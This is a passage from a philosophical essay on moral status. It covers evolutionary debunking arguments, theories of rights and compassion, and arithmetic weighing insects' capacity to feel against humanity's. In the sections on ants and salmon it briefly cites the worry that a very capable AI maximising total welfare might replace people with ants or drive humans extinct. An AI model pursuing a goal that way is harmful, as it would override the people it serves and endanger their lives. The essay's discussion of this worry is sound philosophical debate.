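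He is right about that sentence. But calling it a category error to give moral weight to machines implies that the people who do it are mistaken about who counts, and the explanation alone can't show this. He compares the error to a taste for sugar, which served people well when sugar was scarce and now gives them diabetes. That taste does lead people astray, because they don't want diabetes. But when a person feels sorry for a wasp, her pity may not keep her from anything she wants. Even if she has fewer descendants because she spends time rescuing insects, that is a failure only if she was trying to have more.

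The explanation may also be incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common view is that the capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation, but some writers think it is a by-product of general intelligence. Even if it is an adaptation, people may reach some moral beliefs by reasoning, much as physicists came to believe in electrons without natural selection favouring that belief. Someone might come to believe that the suffering of distant strangers matters because she has grasped that pointless suffering is bad. A defender of the wasp can't simply assume that people reach moral beliefs this way, since that is part of the dispute, but anyone who says that evolution explains all of morality is assuming that they don't.

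### A definition of "moral"

The fourth premise would be secure if "moral patient" just meant "party to the compact". G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known argument against definitions like this. People who understand the words "good" and "pleasant" can still ask whether something they know to be pleasant is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", Moore thought, that question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. He applied the same argument to any other natural property that someone might equate with goodness. One of his targets was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, whom he accused of confusing what is more evolved with what is better.

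Moore's test is easy to apply here. People can ask, much as the woman at the back door does, whether the agony of a creature outside our compact matters morally, and they can disagree about the answer.

Moore's argument has a well-known weakness, though. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. For most of history people could sensibly wonder whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O, even though it was. So a defender of the compact could drop the claim about meaning and say that research has revealed what moral status is, as chemistry revealed what water is.

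This reply shows only that such a discovery is possible. Chemists could say that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because its molecular structure explained what people already knew about water, such as how it boils and what it dissolves. An account of moral status would likewise have to fit most of what people are already confident about. Suppose a tribe honours its commitments to its own members but tortures the prisoners it takes from its neighbours. Almost everyone would say that the tribe wrongs the prisoners. But the prisoners are outside the tribe's compact, so the proposed account implies that it does not wrong them, unless the account's defender includes them in a wider compact that neither tribe knows about.

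Some defenders of evolutionary ethics question the gap between facts and values that Moore's argument depends on. According to one such defence, published in The New Atlantis, an ethics based on evolution is not objective in any absolute sense, but that does not mean anything goes. It mentions Robert J. Richards, a historian of science, as someone who gives less weight to the distinction between "is" and "ought". Richards has argued that because evolution has disposed people to act for the good of their community, they ought to do so, in roughly the sense that thunder ought to follow lightning.

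People do use "ought" to make predictions. If someone says that thunder ought to come and it doesn't, the forecast was mistaken, but the storm has done nothing wrong. When a man robs his neighbours, though, people think that he has failed to do what he ought to have done, rather than that they predicted his behaviour badly. Dearnaley's favourite example in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* is an engineer who says that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam, meaning that it will fall down without one. He grants that this leaves out the authority that moral demands seem to have, and says that he isn't interested in discussing that part of the word's meaning. But if he sets aside the question of what people really owe, he can't use what remains to tell someone who cares about wasps that she owes them nothing.

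### A rule for groups

If the claim is read as an instruction, people should do whatever best serves the fitness of their group. Wasps would then count morally only as far as that helped the group. One of Dearnaley's critics pointed out that it would also be right for a tribe to kill the men of a neighbouring tribe and father children with the women, and that Genghis Khan would be among the most virtuous people who ever lived.

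In Choi and Bowles's simulation, altruists who were also hostile to outsiders spread by winning wars, so the objection isn't biologically far-fetched. Dearnaley answers by defining the group more widely. He agrees that a "tribe" on the savannah meant a small band, but he thinks that in a world of eight billion people and several nuclear arsenals, sensible people will take it to mean roughly the human species and its pets. Conquest then harms the group that counts instead of benefiting it.

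That may well be good advice for today, but it makes the wrongness of massacre depend on military technology. Most people think the Mongols wronged their victims in the thirteenth century, when nobody could retaliate with missiles. Another reader observed that technologically advanced peoples are still destroying one another, so it isn't obvious that widening the tribe is the intelligent choice for everyone. A rule of maximum fitness would also make it wrong to become a nun, or for a couple to stop at one child when they could feed six.

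T. H. Huxley, a biologist who publicly defended Darwin, rejected the rule altogether. In *Evolution and Ethics*, Fieser (2001) lists him among the critics who held that human culture, not natural selection, created ethics. In an 1893 lecture, Huxley said that a society's ethical progress depends on combating the natural process, and that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does.

A milder rule avoids most of these problems: people should not endanger their group's survival, but are otherwise free. Much of Dearnaley's practical advice takes this form, because he fears human extinction. Hardly anyone would object to the milder rule, and it would justify the woman in destroying the nest if the wasps threatened her child's life. But it no longer excludes anyone from moral concern. Once the group is safe, the rule leaves open whether its members should also be gentle with wasps,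 and using a quicker pesticide puts no human group at risk.

### Dolls, adopted children and whoever else people choose

A defender of the compact might argue that concern for animals is a kind of accident, since people pity a wounded animal because they evolved to respond to wounded people. Darwin explained care for the helpless in a similar way. Dearnaley, in arguing that AI systems aren't moral patients, compares them to dolls, which set off parental instincts without being children. The defender could try the same comparison on animals.

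The comparison with dolls seems to favour the other side. If someone comforts a doll because she believes it is unhappy, her pity depends on a false belief, and telling her that dolls feel nothing is enough to correct it. Pity for a wasp in pain depends on the belief that the wasp is in pain, which the woman has granted. That belief isn't false just because the capacity for pity evolved among people who needed one another's help. To show that the pity is misplaced, one would have to find some other false belief that it depends on.

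A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick has been fooled, as far as its genes are concerned. So has a couple who adopt a stranger's baby, by the same standard, and nobody concludes that the baby has no claim on them. (They may of course get a great deal out of it, as people do from dogs.)

Critics of Dearnaley also argue that if morality is a compact that societies build on top of their instincts, people may include whomever they like. They have already included pets, ancestors and sacred cattle, and nothing in evolutionary history prevents them from including wasps. Dearnaley in effect replies that including some beings would take a lot of resources or be dangerous. He has given reasons for caution about very capable machines and quadrillions of ants, but these don't support a general rule that outsiders can't be moral patients.

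The critics' point helps the wasp less than it may seem. If people may include wasps, they may also leave them out, or include them and later expel them. A being whose status depends on people's choice to include it has no grounds for complaint if they don't. A defender of wasps needs a reason why people *should* include them, so she has to return to the wasp's pain and argue, with Bentham or Nagel, that pain matters whoever has it.

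### Whether a capacity can outgrow its origin

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer accepted that altruism began as an evolved disposition to help relatives and fellow members of a group. But he thought reasoning could extend it to outsiders, and he compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. A man who takes more than his share of the food has to justify himself to the others. "Because it's good for me" won't persuade them, so he has to offer a reason that they could accept too. Singer thought that once people are used to giving reasons of this kind, they find it hard to stop at the edge of the group. If my interests don't count for more than my neighbour's just because they are mine, it is difficult to see why my group's interests should count for more just because it is my group.

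Arithmetic may have developed in much the same way. Being able to count their goats gave people an advantage, and they didn't need to know about prime numbers to keep goats. Yet people used abilities that arose for entirely practical reasons to discover that there are infinitely many primes.

Singer's escalator argument is weakest where it extends moral concern beyond humanity. A tribesman who has to justify himself to other tribesmen has a motive to find reasons they can accept. Strangers from the next valley can also ask him for reasons, but wasps can't. If the demand for justification comes from those who are able to make it, the escalator should stop at the edge of humanity, roughly where Carruthers would stop it. Singer needs the further premise that an interest counts because of what it is, not because its owner can argue for it. Reasoning may well lead people to accept that premise,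 but consistency alone doesn't require it. The woman could apply the same rule to every being that can ask her for a justification, and to no others, and still be consistent.

History also gives Singer some support, independent of the logic. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue against people they call evoconservatives, who think that humans evolved a tribal morality and that attempts to widen it will fail. Buchanan and Powell point to the abolition of slavery in much of the world, the growth of human rights and the spread of concern for animals. We wouldn't expect these changes from a strictly tribal species. Concern for animals is the most striking, because animals can neither repay kindness nor retaliate, so the people who extended it weren't choosing partners to cooperate with.

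Their explanation is that moral psychology is flexible. People who grow up among signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, violent raids or competition for scarce food, tend to develop an exclusive morality. In safer and richer conditions, with institutions that let strangers cooperate, an inclusive morality becomes feasible and people often develop one. If this is right, natural selection gave people a capacity to adjust the boundary of the group to their circumstances, rather than fixing the boundary itself, and many people now live in circumstances that hardly anyone enjoyed before. The theory also predicts that people will become more exclusive again if they are frightened, whether by real danger or by a demagogue.

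Buchanan and Powell show that people can extend concern beyond any group that natural selection would have favoured protecting. Whether this is progress is a moral question, which an evoconservative might answer differently. But the historical record refutes one version of the woman's argument, that caring about outsiders is so contrary to human nature that nobody could have a duty to do it.

### What evolution leaves standing

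Perhaps the origin of moral beliefs undermines them altogether, which would be more worrying for both sides than a limit on their scope. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Fieser includes Frances Power Cobbe among the early critics of evolutionary ethics, which she thought incompatible with a universal and unchanging morality. Darwin's example illustrates her worry, since people living like bees would feel as sure of their duties as we feel of ours.

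Sharon Street turned this worry into a dilemma in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and asks moral realists how that influence is related to the independent truths they believe in:

- If there is no relation, natural selection has pushed people's beliefs in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if many of the beliefs were correct, as if someone had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat.
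- If there is a relation, presumably ancestors who grasped the moral truth had more offspring. But there is a simpler explanation of why people value their children's survival, which is that those who did so left more children. The truth of the belief adds nothing to the explanation.

Street's dilemma threatens Nagel's claim that pain is bad, whoever has it, because believing that claim could have helped people's ancestors whether or not it was true.

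But Street's conclusion doesn't help someone who wants to exclude wasps. She concludes that what matters depends on what people value, not that nothing matters, so a person's reasons are those that follow from her own values when she thinks them through. The woman's reasons concerning the wasps would then depend on what else she cares about. If she thinks a stranger's agony matters because of what agony is like, her values may commit her to caring about the wasp, but they may not if she cares about strangers only as fellow humans. The dilemma also applies as much to "outsiders don't count" as to "pain is bad", and natural selection surely explains the first belief if it explains any moral belief.

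Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued from this difference in a 2012 article and in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They think evolution discredits some moral beliefs but not others. A belief can pass their test if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't aim at truth. The belief that each person should put herself or her relatives first fails, because it is what natural selection would produce. They think the principle of universal benevolence passes. This principle, which they take from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, holds that one individual's good is no more important than anyone else's, from the point of view of the universe. Treating strangers' good as equal to one's own would have made people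 much less likely to pass on their genes, so natural selection can't explain why people find the principle convincing. They conclude that the ability to reason leads people to accept it.

On this view, the evolutionary account of morality counts against the woman, because it gives her reason to distrust feelings like her sense that wasps are none of her business, but not the abstract thought that a wasp's good is as real as hers.

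Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that the argument defeats itself. Universal benevolence is the principle that everyone's good matters equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. Utilitarians like Singer rely on the belief that suffering is bad to specify this, and natural selection could easily have produced that belief too. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, and any defense of that belief might work for partiality as well.

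De Lazari-Radek and Singer's best answer is that people know pain is bad directly, by being in pain, rather than inferring it from a feeling about pain that might have been different. Kammerer attacks this claim on other grounds, and whether it holds depends on how far people can trust introspection about value. It does at least distinguish the belief that pain is bad from the belief that outsiders don't count, which nobody learns by direct acquaintance with anything.

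Kahane's objection seems right about the general method. If we use evolution to discredit the moral beliefs we dislike, we have to apply it to the others too. Doing so leaves Singer with less than he wants, since it doesn't establish that the wasp's pain matters. It leaves the woman with even less. She hoped the history of morality would justify limiting moral concern to humans, but it only explains why she would expect such a limit.

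## From counting morally to having rights and being owed compassion

Suppose the woman with the wasps' nest accepts that wasps' pain matters for their own sake. She still hasn't accepted that wasps have rights or that she owes them compassion. Philosophers who agree about which beings matter often disagree about whether those beings have rights and whether we owe them compassion.

### Claims and duties

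In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that judges used the word "right" for several different things, and he thought "claim" was the best word for the strictest of them. If a landowner has a claim that his neighbour stay off his land, the neighbour has a duty to him to stay off. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each side. A privilege is only the absence of a duty. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but don't agree to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and they don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish.

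If the wasps have a claim that the woman leave the nest alone, she has a duty to them to leave it alone. She therefore has no privilege to destroy it, even if she thinks she does.

A person can have a duty without anyone having a claim against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of charity, which rich people have a duty to give but don't owe to anyone in particular. A rich man who gives nothing may act wrongly, but he doesn't wrong any particular beggar. By contrast, someone who breaks a duty to a particular person usually ought to apologise to that person or make up for it.

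Hohfeld's scheme doesn't explain what makes a duty owed to a particular being. The two main explanations, the will theory and the interest theory, have different implications for animals.

### Control or benefit

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. According to Pomona College's course notes on his paper, the holder can insist that the other person perform the duty or release him from it. Suppose a man promises a friend that he will look after the friend's mother. The mother benefits, but Hart thought the right belonged to the friend, who can release the man from his promise.

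Babies and animals can't release anyone from a duty. Hart accepted that people have duties not to mistreat them, but he thought that speaking of the rights of babies or animals made "an idle use" of the expression.

According to the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, whether or not the holder can control anything. Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* defines a right as a claim to something and against someone. He thought a being with interests can have such a claim because somebody else can press it. A lawyer can act for an infant who doesn't know what a claim is, and Feinberg saw no reason a lawyer couldn't do the same for a dog. He suspected that most people already believe in animal rights without saying so, since they think animals are owed decent treatment.

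Joseph Raz's version is stricter. He says that someone has a right if some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. He adds that the being must be capable of having rights, which for a living creature means that its well-being matters ultimately, not just for what it contributes to something else. So having an interest isn't always enough. A woman has a strong interest in the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, but he has the right to the money.

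An ordinary adult has rights on both Hart's and Raz's theories. She can allow a surgeon to cut her or refuse, and her interest in not being cut is a good reason for other people not to cut her. A dog has no rights on Hart's theory, because it can't release anyone from a duty. On Raz's theory, it has a right not to be kicked if its well-being matters ultimately and its interest in not being kicked is a sufficient reason for people to have a duty not to kick it. An infant also has no rights on Hart's theory, and many people who accept that result for dogs object strongly to it for infants.

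In "Children's Rights" (1976; reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992), Neil MacCormick treats infants as the test of the whole dispute. He thinks it barely contestable that every child has a right to care, nurture and, if possible, love. A will theorist might say that some adult controls the duty on the baby's behalf. MacCormick answers that the adult who normally acts for a baby is its parent, who is also the one with the duty. Parents can't excuse themselves from feeding their children. Officials who take a neglected child into care find someone else to do what the parents should have done, but they don't excuse the parents, whom a court may still punish.

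A will theorist can reply that the dispute is only about a word, since everyone agrees that somebody must feed the baby. MacCormick thinks the word matters. People might want children fed well so that they won't cost taxpayers money later or, in a joke he borrows from Jonathan Swift, so that they will improve the national diet when eaten. These would be reasons to feed children, but they couldn't show that children have a *right* to food, just as wanting fat turkeys at Christmas couldn't show that turkeys have a right to eat well. MacCormick says that people who ascribe a right to care to children assume that care is normally good for every child, and that withholding it from any child would be wrong, whatever others might gain.

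This seems a good reply to the charge that talk of infants' rights is idle, although Hart could make much of the same point by saying that the duty exists for the child's sake. It also suggests that someone who claims that wasps have rights would have to show that a quick death is better for any wasp than a slow one, which is presumably true, and that denying a wasp a quick death would be wrong whatever others might gain, which is much harder to show. MacCormick himself is inclined to think that nobody can believe in moral rights without believing in respect for persons.

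MacCormick also thinks that a right can exist before anyone has the matching duty. Under a Scottish statute of 1964, the children of someone who dies without a will have a right to part of the estate before there is an executor to hand it over. A strict follower of Hohfeld could answer that everyone else already has a duty not to take any of the estate. Still, people are often more certain that someone has a right than about who must satisfy it. MacCormick's example is every child's right to an education. A stray dog's right to care, if it has one, would be similar.

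### Humanity and respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hohfeld's definition of a claim leaves open how strong the corresponding duty is. So a dog might have a claim not to be hurt but lack a right in the stronger sense, which is a claim that ordinary gains to others don't override.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered the formula "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" for a view of this kind. On this view, people may sacrifice an animal if other people or animals gain more than it loses, but may not sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Suppose an experiment would cause one subject a day of severe pain and spare fifty others the same. The formula allows the experiment if they are all dogs, but if they are all human, it forbids the experiment unless the subject agrees. It still limits what people may do to animals.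 For example, it doesn't allow them to cause a rabbit agony to make a shampoo slightly nicer, since hardly anyone would think the benefit was greater than the harm.

Nozick wasn't satisfied with the formula. He thought utilitarianism was incomplete even for animals. He also worried that if people may sacrifice animals because people have a higher status, beings of a still higher status might be entitled to sacrifice people.

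Warren Quinn offered a rationale for a division like this in 1984. As Mogensen explains, Quinn distinguished the morality of humanity from the morality of respect. The morality of humanity requires humane concern for any creature that can fare well or badly. The morality of respect limits what others may do to a rational agent, because she has authority over her own life even if she uses it unwisely. Quinn and McMahan both think many animals fall under the morality of humanity only.

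We owe an adult both concern for her good and respect, and these sometimes conflict. A doctor who secretly gives a competent patient a drug she has refused may do her good, but he doesn't respect her. People don't make that complaint about hiding a dog's pill in cheese.

McMahan uses respect to explain why killing a person is so wrong. Killing an old, gloomy man seems just as wrong as killing a young, cheerful one, although the young man loses far more good life. If that loss were what made killing wrong, killing the old man would be less wrong. McMahan therefore thinks a person's capacity to direct her own life gives her a standing that doesn't depend on how good that life is.

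An infant isn't a rational agent, so respect doesn't yet cover her. MacCormick's argument doesn't entirely solve this problem, because an infant's interests bring her under humanity, and humanity alone may allow people to trade her interests against others'. McMahan accepts that newborns probably fall below the threshold for respect, though he says this conclusion troubles him. *Moral Status* avoids a single threshold by allowing rights of different strengths, but DeGrazia and Millum still need separate reasons to extend rights to human beings who aren't persons in their sense.

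### Respect without welfare

Mogensen asks whether any being could come under respect without coming under humanity. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing, judges competently, knows enough about her situation and acts on her judgments, and nobody has manipulated her into having the values she has. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous. None of it requires her ever to have felt joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

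1. A being can fare well or badly only if it is capable of emotions, moods, pains or similar states.
2. A being can be autonomous without being capable of any such states.
3. So an autonomous being may have no welfare.
4. Some of the duties that people owe to autonomous beings rest on respect for their authority over their own lives, and not on concern for their welfare.
5. So people can owe duties to a being that has no welfare.

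One objection to the fourth premise is that respecting someone's choices means respecting her view of what is good *for her*, and nothing is good for Artemis. Mogensen answers with the example of a vegan whose housemate secretly adds a little meat to her lentil stew because he thinks she needs more protein to look after her sick mother. He wrongs her, even if she avoids meat for moral reasons and not for her own benefit.

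The example shows that respect covers more than a person's views about her own good. It doesn't quite show that respect is due to someone who has no good at all, since the vegan has a welfare. So Mogensen also asks whether people could permissibly kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry, and he thinks they couldn't. This is close to Chalmers's judgment about Vulcans, and anyone who suspects that Chalmers's readers are secretly imagining a Vulcan with feelings will suspect that Mogensen's readers are doing the same with Artemis.

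Artemis wouldn't have every claim that an ordinary person has. Mogensen points out that someone who asks for money for food or medicine has some claim to help, but someone who asks for money to give to her church doesn't, even if the church matters more to her. So people might owe it to Artemis not to interfere with her projects, but owe her little or no help with them.

Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis must be conscious. But he doubts that consciousness alone could explain her standing, because he isn't sure that a creature much like Chalmers's blob, which only ever hears a low, muffled tone, has a higher status than an unconscious organism.

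The two theories of rights and the two parts of morality sort beings in much the same way:

| Being | Can have claims on the will theory | Can have claims on the interest theory | Comes under humanity | Comes under respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Dog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artemis | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Hart's theory seems to describe what people owe to agents, and Feinberg's what they owe to creatures that can suffer. Some philosophers have concluded that there is no single idea of a right that both theories describe. If so, the question of whether wasps have rights may not have one answer, even for people who agree about everything else.

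### Whether anyone can owe compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer made compassion the basis of all morality. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he argued that every deliberate act aims at somebody's good or harm, and that an act aimed at the agent's own good is selfish and has no moral worth. He thought an act could have moral worth only if it came from compassion, by which he meant being moved directly by another's suffering, much as by one's own. In its weaker form, compassion stops people from harming others, which he thought was the source of justice, and in its stronger form it makes them help. He thought compassion applied to animals as much as to people, and he found Kant's view that people have no duties to animals revolting.

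Schopenhauer gives less support than one might expect to the idea that people *owe* anyone compassion. He thought Kant's unconditional "ought" was a leftover from divine commandments and that each person's character is inborn. He would have thought less of a woman who felt nothing for a dying wasp, but he didn't believe an argument could make her feel anything for it.

Kant wrote that a duty to love would be absurd, because nobody can love by deciding to. But people can decide to help, so morality can require help. He also argued that if my friend is suffering and I can't help him, sharing his pain makes two people suffer instead of one, and it can't be a duty to increase the evil in the world. Still, he thought people should cultivate their sympathy, for example by not avoiding sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because sympathy can get them to do what the thought of duty alone might not.

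Kant seems right that nobody can summon a feeling on demand. So the woman can't owe the wasps a feeling of pity, but she can adopt compassion as a policy whether or not she feels pity. Kant's objection to commanding feelings doesn't prevent people from owing animals compassion in this sense. He had a different reason for denying that they owe it. He held that all duties are duties to persons.

Martha Nussbaum thinks even the feeling of compassion depends partly on judgments, which people can examine and correct. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she says people feel compassion when they judge that someone's suffering is serious and undeserved, and that the sufferer's good is one of the things they care about. Aristotle thought they must also believe that something similar could happen to them. Nussbaum thinks this belief often helps but isn't necessary.

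The woman could easily make the first two judgments about a wasp that takes a day to die of insecticide, since its suffering may be serious and wasps can't deserve anything. She doesn't make the third because she doesn't care how things go for wasps. Nussbaum's conditions explain why she feels no compassion, but it would take an argument like Bentham's or Nagel's to show that she ought to care.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, by which he means feeling what one thinks another person feels, is a poor guide to whom people should help. In one experiment he describes, people read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of children with a stronger case. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it draws attention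 to one child and away from the others. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about others without sharing their feelings, and thinking about what would help them.

Bloom's argument is less of a threat to Schopenhauer than it seems, because Schopenhauer denied that a compassionate person imagines himself in the sufferer's place. He insisted that the compassionate person stays aware throughout that the pain is someone else's. But the argument does count against using empathy to find out who is owed compassion. If people can't imagine what it is like to be a wasp, that shows a limit of their imagination and is very little evidence about what they owe to wasps.

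### Compassion outside justice

John Rawls separated compassion from justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that a being is owed justice if it can have a conception of its own good and a sense of justice, but he left open whether these capacities are also necessary. He was certain that cruelty to animals is wrong, and wrote that their capacity for pleasure and pain "clearly imposes duties of compassion and humanity in their case". He didn't try to explain these duties, because he thought a theory of justice was only part of morality and saw no natural way to extend his contract theory to animals. Cohen, who denied that animals have rights, similarly thought he was obliged to exercise his dog.

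Compassion may therefore be owed where there is no right. Suppose a town has promised pensions to its retired workers but could spend the money on a shelter for stray dogs instead. If the workers have a right to their pensions and the dogs are owed only compassion, the town should pay the pensions, even if the shelter would relieve somewhat more suffering. It should still help the dogs if it can find the money elsewhere.

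The distinction works less well for cruelty than for help. People who can't help every stray may choose which ones to help, so no particular stray has a right to be helped, just as no particular beggar has a right to a rich man's charity. The duty not to torture dogs allows no such choice, because it covers every dog. If torturing a dog is wrong for the dog's own sake, an interest theorist will say that each dog has a right not to be tortured. Hart would say that people have a strict duty but the dog has no right. Rawls's wording is compatible with both views, because a duty "in their case" could be a duty to animals or only a duty about them.

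### Losing a claim

Even a being that has rights can lose one of them. Suppose a man attacks a stranger with a knife, and she can save her life only by killing him. Most people think she may kill him and wouldn't wrong him by doing so. A common explanation is that he has forfeited his right not to be killed by her. He can still feel pain and reason, so if this explanation is correct, neither consciousness nor rational agency guarantees that someone keeps a particular right.

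The attacker is still a moral patient. If the woman he attacks can stop him just as safely by shutting a door, she may not kill him. Once the police have handcuffed him, nobody may torture him, and if he is bleeding, someone should call an ambulance. John Locke wrote that people may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger, because he has declared war on all mankind. This comparison describes reasonably well what a victim may do during the attack, but it doesn't justify mistreating a prisoner or tormenting a tiger.

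He may also be owed compassion. Nussbaum's condition about desert doesn't exclude him, because a man can deserve prison without deserving to bleed to death.

A wasp probably can't forfeit a claim by stinging someone. McMahan thinks an attacker loses his claim against defensive killing only if he is morally responsible for the threat he poses. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that even an innocent attacker loses it, because he will otherwise violate his victim's right not to be killed. A wasp isn't responsible for anything, and since it has no duties, its sting can't violate anyone's rights. So if the wasps above the back door have claims, the woman can't say they forfeited them by threatening her child. She can say her child's claim is much stronger than theirs, but then she needs a way to compare it with the claims of several thousand wasps.

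## What follows if every creature counts by its capacity to feel

One way to compare a child's claim with the claims of several thousand wasps is to weight each creature by how much it can feel and add up the weights. If a wasp can feel a millionth as much as a child, a nest of 5,000 wasps counts for 0.005 of a child, and the woman may destroy it to save her child's life. But if the nest has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the child, leaving it alone carries an expected loss of 0.001 of a child, while destroying it carries a loss of 0.005. She should then spare the nest, unless she also allows for the wasps having weeks left to live and the child having decades.

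This seems a reasonable way to think about one nest. Adding up every insect on Earth gives much stranger results, and some people conclude that it must be a mistake to tie moral concern to consciousness at all.

### Ten trillion human equivalents

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's two premises were that people owe concern in proportion to the capacity for valenced experience, and that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's. With about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive, the sum is

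10<sup>19</sup> × 1/1,000,000 = 10<sup>13</sup>

Together, the insects have as much capacity for feeling as ten trillion people. About eight billion people are alive, so the insects count for 1,250 times as much as humanity.

Nobody has measured the millionth, so it is worth varying:

| An insect's capacity, as a share of a human's | Human equivalents in 10<sup>19</sup> insects | Insects' total compared with humanity's |
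|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,250,000 times as large |
| One millionth | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,250 times as large |
| One billionth | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.25 times as large |
| One 1.25-billionth | 8 billion | Equal |
| One trillionth | 10 million | 1/800 as large |

Insects' total capacity to feel exceeds humanity's unless each insect has less than about one part in 1.25 billion of a human's capacity. Doubt about whether insects feel anything doesn't change much. If each insect would have a millionth of a human's capacity, a 10% chance that insects feel at all still makes their expected total 125 times humanity's. Humanity's total would be larger only if that chance were below about 1 in 1,250.

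### Ants, predators and salmon

Dearnaley, who thinks animals have only the moral weight that people lend them, gets a similar result from ants alone. He puts their number at 20 quadrillion and imagines a very capable AI that tries to maximise everyone's welfare. If each ant counted as much as a person, ants would outweigh humanity by 2.5 million to one. He then weights creatures by the logarithm of their number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and an ant about 10<sup>8</sup>, so a human would count for 14 and an ant for 8, and ants would still outweigh humanity by more than a million to one.

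Dearnaley also points out that an ant needs only about a ten-millionth of the resources a person needs, so the food and space that keep one person comfortable could support ten million ants. If each ant counted for a millionth of a person, those ants would count for as much as ten people, and anyone who wanted the largest possible total would gradually replace people with ants. The same is true of any weight above a ten-millionth, even though at exactly a ten-millionth all the ants now alive would count for only two billion people, a quarter of humanity. Dearnaley proposes making each species' weight roughly proportional to the resources it uses. He admits that this is a fudge with no justification except that it produces the result people want.

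Even if we settled how much each animal counts, taking full responsibility for every animal with a nervous system would be an enormous job. Society would have to find other food for predators, and many snakes refuse food that doesn't move. Parasites might need living tissue grown without nerves. Cats hunt even when they are well fed, so their prey would still need protection. Letting predators die out wouldn't work, because after people eliminated wolves from much of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and many plants and insects disappeared.

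If hunger, disease and predation all ended, every species would also need birth control. A pair of salmon lays thousands of eggs. If nearly all of them survived, a river would have room for only one breeding pair, and the next generation would all be siblings. To avoid this, each pair would have to produce just over two viable eggs. Dearnaley fears that if the first superintelligent machines attempted all this, they could drive humans extinct.

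These difficulties seem real, but most come from assuming that people must protect animals from nature and from one another. Someone can believe that a deer's pain matters, and that she must not torture it, without believing that she must protect the deer from wolves.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

People who are sure of the argument's premises will accept that insects come first, while those who are sure that this conclusion is absurd will reject at least one premise. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that the premises threaten humanity's priority, but they are "of two minds" about what to conclude. One is tempted to think humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that demotes humanity so radically.

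In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel gives an example that may push readers towards rejecting a premise. He takes it from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a man breeds gnats called yayflies that spend their few hours of adult life in intense joy. Schwitzgebel supposes that a breeding station could produce 100 million yayflies a day for what it costs to keep one person alive. He allows only one chance in a thousand that they feel anything, and assumes that if they do, each enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. Over a human lifetime, which he rounds up to 100,000 days, the station's expected output is

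1/1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

human lifetimes' worth of pleasure, against one for the person. (Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, apparently by a slip.) He invites anyone who dislikes this result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be wrong.

One reader replied that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion that we should breed yayflies. Anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for whoever has it, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is better seems to reach the same conclusion. The reply is partly right, because such a person does have a reason to breed yayflies. But she can still think that other things matter more, such as what she owes to people who already exist.

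### Sebo's answer

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023) adapts a problem from Derek Parfit. Suppose a million people have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each would have nearly twice as much in total, so that seems better. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end up with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and the total is larger than ever. Parfit called it repugnant to conclude that this last population is the best. Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that if we must choose between creating humans and ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should create the ants, all else being equal.

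Sebo's argument assumes that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, that the best world has the greatest total of pleasure over pain, and that people ought to bring about the best world they can. A person could avoid the conclusion by rejecting any one of these assumptions, but Sebo would rather accept it. He says every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that people would probably find this conclusion implausible even if it were true, because they are self-interested and bad at grasping large numbers.

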